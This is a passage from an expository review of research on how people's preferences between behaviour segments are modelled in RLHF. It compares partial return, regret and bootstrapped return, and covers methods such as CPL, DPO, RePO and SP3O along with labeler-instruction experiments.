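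These methods compare complete attempts at the same task, so partial return and regret can differ only because of luck, for instance if a website is down during one attempt. The choice of model matters more for excerpts that stop partway through a task. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the standard approach for clips of behaviour, combining the predicted rewards of each step.

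In much agent training, a program checks whether the agent has completed the task, and no preferences are involved. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines this set-up. Baldo and colleagues describe such automatic checks as the standard source of rewards where they are possible. *Rufus-Air* (2026) left agent tasks out of its RLHF stage because its reward model could not reliably judge whether a response met complex requirements.

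One result from Zhu and colleagues fits the argument that advantages make good rewards. In a small grid game where they could calculate the exact value of every action, using these values as step-by-step rewards made agents more reliable, especially when they had few moves. In a tool-use test where exact values were unavailable, other methods of crediting individual steps did not make agents more reliable.

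Baldo and colleagues come closest to the mistake that the second paper describes. They trained a reward model on clinical psychologists' preferences between single counselling replies. They then trained a chatbot through conversations with a simulated patient, using the average score of up to four replies as the reward. If the psychologists chose by regret, this method treats advantages as rewards across several turns. Because the scores are averaged, a constant error raises every conversation's reward by the same amount and doesn't favour longer conversations.

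The chatbot's scores kept rising while its results on a separate counselling test improved and then declined. The same thing happened when the chatbot was trained on one reply at a time, so combining scores across turns probably didn't cause the decline.

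## Later responses: a new learning method, instructed labelers and a third model

The second paper suggested skipping the reward function and acting greedily on learned advantages. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), by Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues including Knox and Niekum, introduced a method called CPL that skips the advantages as well and trains the policy directly on people's choices.

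### Learning the policy directly

CPL relies on a variant of reinforcement learning in which the agent earns a bonus for varied behaviour. At each step it receives the reward minus α times the logarithm of the probability of its action, where α sets how much variety is worth. The best policy then doesn't always take the single best action, but it gives better actions higher probabilities. The relation is exact:

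A(s, a) = α × log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the optimal policy takes action a in state s. If α is 1, an action that the policy takes 80% of the time has an advantage of log 0.8 = −0.22, and one that it takes 20% of the time has an advantage of −1.61. Even the best action usually has an advantage a little below 0, because the value of a state now includes the bonus for variety.

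Hejna and colleagues put these log-probabilities into the regret formula where the advantages were. Leaving out the discount factor, this gives

P(1 preferred to 2) = logistic(α × sum of log-probabilities in 1 − α × sum of log-probabilities in 2)

Training minimises the same cross-entropy loss as before. Suppose α is 1 and the policy gives a probability of 0.8 to each of the two actions in one segment and 0.2 to each of the two in another. Multiplying the probabilities within each segment gives 0.64 and 0.04, so the formula predicts that a person will prefer the first segment with probability 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. If the person does prefer it, the loss is only 0.06. Training adjusts the policy until its predictions fit the recorded choices, without a reward function or trial and error.

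This also removes the constant-shift problem. In the earlier example with two squares, every learned score was 1.1 too high. That can't happen with CPL, because a score of 1.1 would mean a probability of e^1.1, or about 3, and a policy's probabilities must add up to 1.

Hejna and colleagues proved that CPL finds the optimal policy if it has unlimited choices that follow regret. With limited data, many policies can fit equally well. Suppose a state offers three actions, and people have compared only the first two and chosen each half the time. Policies with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 both fit these choices as well as possible, but the second mostly takes an action nobody has judged. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected segment's sum by a number below 1. If that number is 0.5, the loss per choice is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second,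 so training favours actions that appear in the data.

CPL is closely related to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method for fine-tuning language models on preferences without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much more likely the model in training is to produce it than a fixed reference model is. Hejna and colleagues show that CPL's derivation also yields DPO when each segment is a single response and both responses answer the same prompt. Partial return and regret predict the same preferences in that case, so DPO's success is not evidence for one over the other. Adding a reference model to CPL gives a version of DPO for longer segments, but in 2023 Hejna and colleagues knew of no multi-step preference data for language models.

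They tested CPL on six simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer. The segments were 64 steps long and came from policies that succeeded about half the time. A program with access to a near-perfect policy labelled them by regret. The main rival method assumed partial return to learn a reward function, then trained a policy to maximise it. With 10,000 comparisons and direct readings of the scene, CPL succeeded more often than this rival on five of the six tasks. With camera images instead, the two methods performed about equally on most tasks, though CPL did better when it had comparisons between all the segments. CPL also trained 1.6 times as fast and used less than a quarter as many parameters.

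Because the labels followed regret by design, these results support the algorithm but not the regret model. A smaller test used 100 or 500 human preferences per dataset on simulated walking and hopping robots. A program first learned to predict the human choices and then labelled many more pairs for CPL. CPL outscored the same rival on three of four datasets, by 109 to 89 on one, but lost by 48 to 72 on the fourth. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the preferences in that dataset didn't follow regret, because one person supplied them using rules planned in advance. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

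### A regret method for language models

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (June 2026) introduces a related method called RePO. Knox and colleagues assume that every later decision is optimal, but RePO assumes that the model that wrote the text so far will also write the rest. A sound first step in a proof therefore gets a worse score if the model would probably get the rest wrong.

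RePO starts from DPO's score and subtracts a penalty for how far the writer's later choices depart from optimal ones. It estimates the penalty by comparing the probabilities that the writer and the model in training give to the later tokens. If the writer's probabilities are unavailable, a simpler version sets them to 1.

The main experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. For general chat, GPT-5-mini scored the responses that made up 16,000 training pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares responses, RePO's length-adjusted win rates were 36.6% for the smaller model and 55.1% for the larger, compared with 23.9% and 32.9% for DPO. But KTO, a method based on psychological research into how people weigh gains and losses, beat RePO on the Arena-Hard test at both sizes, by 30.4% to 27.1% and 63.9% to 60.1%.

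In mathematics, each training pair consisted of a correct answer and an incorrect one. Before any of this training, the larger model solved 61.2% of the problems in the MATH test. Its score rose to 65.5% with RePO and 67.4% with KTO, but fell to 56.7% with DPO. In these tests, the researchers tuned the training settings only for RePO, and its learning rate was ten times that of the other methods, so some of RePO's lead over DPO may come from tuning.

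Another test added training pairs in which the worse response was a correct solution with its ending cut off. On a set of school maths problems, this raised the smaller model's score with DPO from 72.6% to 77.7% but left its score with RePO at about 80%. The researchers conclude that RePO already has a bias against unfinished reasoning, which DPO must learn from extra data. However, elsewhere in the paper they report a score of 77.3% for DPO without the extra pairs, which would reduce the improvement to 0.4 percentage points.

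RePO's designers motivate it with research on how people imagine alternatives to what happened, but these experiments used no preferences from people. The results suggest that a regret-based objective can train language models well, whether or not people judge by regret.

### Changing how people answer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit the model, rather than the reverse, without changing what those people value. The April 2026 version of their paper reports five experiments, mostly in the delivery game, with participants randomly assigned to groups.

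In one experiment, 39 people saw each segment's partial return on the screen, 43 saw its regret, and a control group of 42 saw neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers. An engineer couldn't normally show these figures, because calculating them requires the reward function that RLHF is trying to learn.

The researchers therefore also tried methods that don't require it. They taught ten people to calculate partial return and ten to calculate regret, let them practise with feedback and asked them to compare 50 pairs each. In a follow-up, new groups had the same training but then judged a different game, in which a spaceship travels to Earth, with different rewards.

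Changing only the question takes much less effort. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and to encourage regret, "Which path reflects better decision-making?" They repeated this experiment with tunnels that send the van to a random place, so that a good decision can turn out badly. Regret differs from the change in expected return in such a game, and to encourage the change in expected return, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

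| Intervention | People per group | Intended model | Shift in choices towards it | Learned rewards |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 39–43 | Partial return | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| | | Regret | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training | 10 | Partial return | Yes (p < 0.01) | Worse |
| | | Regret | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Partial return | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
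| | | Regret | None | Better |
| New question | 9 | Partial return | Small (p < 0.05) | Better |
| | | Regret | Not significant | Better |
| New question, game with chance | 10 | Change in expected return | Not significant | Better |
| | | Regret | Not significant | Mixed |

The last column compares each group with its control group, based on the researchers' reading of graphs rather than significance tests. Training people to use partial return changed their choices as intended but made the learned rewards worse. The researchers attribute this to partial return's identifiability problems. In their conclusion, however, they say that all the training improved the learned rewards, which contradicts their table of results.

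Regret training didn't carry over to the spaceship game. People who had it reported more difficulty concentrating than those trained in partial return, and the researchers suspect that it tired them out. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people's preferences already fitted the regret model better than the preferences of people trained in partial return fitted the partial return model. This finding about untrained people is probably the paper's most important result for the original dispute, because it suggests that preferences tend to follow regret beyond the delivery game. But the spaceship game was also a grid game whose rewards the researchers had taught, so the setting wasn't very different.

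In the experiment with tunnels, the question meant to make people choose by the change in expected return instead shifted their choices significantly towards regret (p < 0.05). Results from nine or ten people per group are also fragile, especially since the tests compared individual answers and each person gave dozens of them.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that designers could deliberately collect both kinds of judgement. Choices based on partial return would show that winning a lottery is better than losing, while those based on regret would show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

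### When people are wrong about the world

Training and better questions don't solve the problem if labelers misunderstand how the environment works. Marklund and Van Roy argue that a program based on regret can then learn the wrong goals. In their example, a robot should reach a treasure as quickly as possible. Suppose the robot stands on the second of seven squares in a row, the treasure is on the seventh, and every step has a reward of −1. In one segment the robot moves one step left, to the edge, and in another it moves two steps right.

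Someone who thinks the row wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer the step left. If the row really ends in a wall, a program that assumes the person's beliefs are correct can't explain this choice as a mistake. It may conclude that the person values the left edge for its own sake and send the robot there.

Marklund and Van Roy propose a model based on the *bootstrapped return*, which adds the person's own estimate of future reward to the partial return:

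bootstrapped return = partial return + V(end state)

V here is whatever the person expects, right or wrong. In the example, the two segments score as follows:

| Person's belief | One step left | Two steps right |
|---|---:|---:|
| The row wraps around | −1 − 1 = −2 | −2 − 3 = −5 |
| The row ends in a wall | −1 − 6 = −7 | −2 − 3 = −5 |

The two people want the same thing and differ only in V. The program estimates the reward function and V separately, so the mistaken belief ends up in V. It can then discard V and train the robot on the reward function, using its own knowledge of the wall. The program can separate the reward function from V because V depends only on where a segment ends. If two segments end on the same square, V cancels and only the rewards can explain the choice.

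Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works if some reward function describes the person's preferences between complete, endless futures, including uncertain ones, and if the person judges every segment by imagining how events would continue, using the same beliefs each time. Those beliefs can be false. Under these assumptions, some reward function and V together reproduce all the person's preferences between segments. In any such pair, the reward function ranks complete futures as the person does. It may be off by a constant, but this doesn't change the ranking when every future is endless.

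The second assumption includes the restrictive condition that the person believes the effects of a segment eventually wear off, so that where the robot starts doesn't affect how much time it spends in each state in the long run. Someone who thinks a crash would wreck a car for good, while an undamaged car would keep driving, doesn't meet this condition. Marklund and Van Roy show that the theorem can cover some exceptions if imaginary states are added to the task.

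They tested the model with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 by 5 grid. One of them wrongly believed that the grid wrapped around. The program recovered the same reward function from both, but even on this small grid it needed about 15,000 choices to reduce its typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about eight times as many choices as the delivery study collected. Learning was faster when both segments in a pair ended on the same square.

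The model also works for people who choose by partial return, since they have a V of 0 everywhere. A program that assumes regret can fail with such people. Suppose staying in a good state gives a reward of −0.1 per step, while leaving gives 0 but leads to a bad state where every step gives −1. Someone who compares single steps by partial return prefers leaving. The program infers that leaving is the better decision, so it leaves. But if people choose by regret and have false beliefs, none of the three models, including bootstrapped return, reliably recovers their goals.

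### Judging the policy on the screen

*SP3O*, from August 2026, assumes that labelers add up the reward so far and estimate how well the current policy will continue, so it doesn't rely on them knowing the optimal behaviour. Suppose the shortest route runs along a cliff and the robot still stumbles often. Walking along the edge may have no regret, because an optimal robot wouldn't fall, but a person who expects this robot to fall will rate that walk lower. Unlike Marklund and Van Roy's model, SP3O requires the person's estimate to be correct within a fixed margin.

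The method collects several judgements of the same pair of segments and converts the share that favour one segment into a difference in score. If 73% favour it, the logistic formula gives a difference of about 1. The method then uses these differences to adjust the policy without a reward model. SP3O outperformed three other methods in most tests on simulated robots and a language model, and its lead grew as tasks became longer. These tests do not show whether people judge segments as the algorithm assumes.

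Knox and colleagues have a reasonable reply to doubts about what labelers know. They acknowledged the assumption, and regret still predicted choices better than partial return in the delivery game, where the best moves were often hard to find, so the model can be useful even when people plan imperfectly. However, the researchers had trained and screened the players, so few of them probably misunderstood the game as badly as the person who thinks the row wraps around. The reply is therefore stronger against doubts about people's planning than against Marklund and Van Roy's objection.

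Nobody appears to have used human choices to compare regret with bootstrapped return based on people's own estimates of the future. Marklund and Van Roy used simulated people, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left the model to future work. Marklund and Van Roy note that Knox and colleagues had briefly explored a version in an appendix, but it used optimal values instead of people's own estimates. The delivery study gives some indication of how the two models might compare. Regret includes the start state's value in full, while bootstrapped return leaves it out, and the weight on that value that best fitted people's choices was about halfway between the two.
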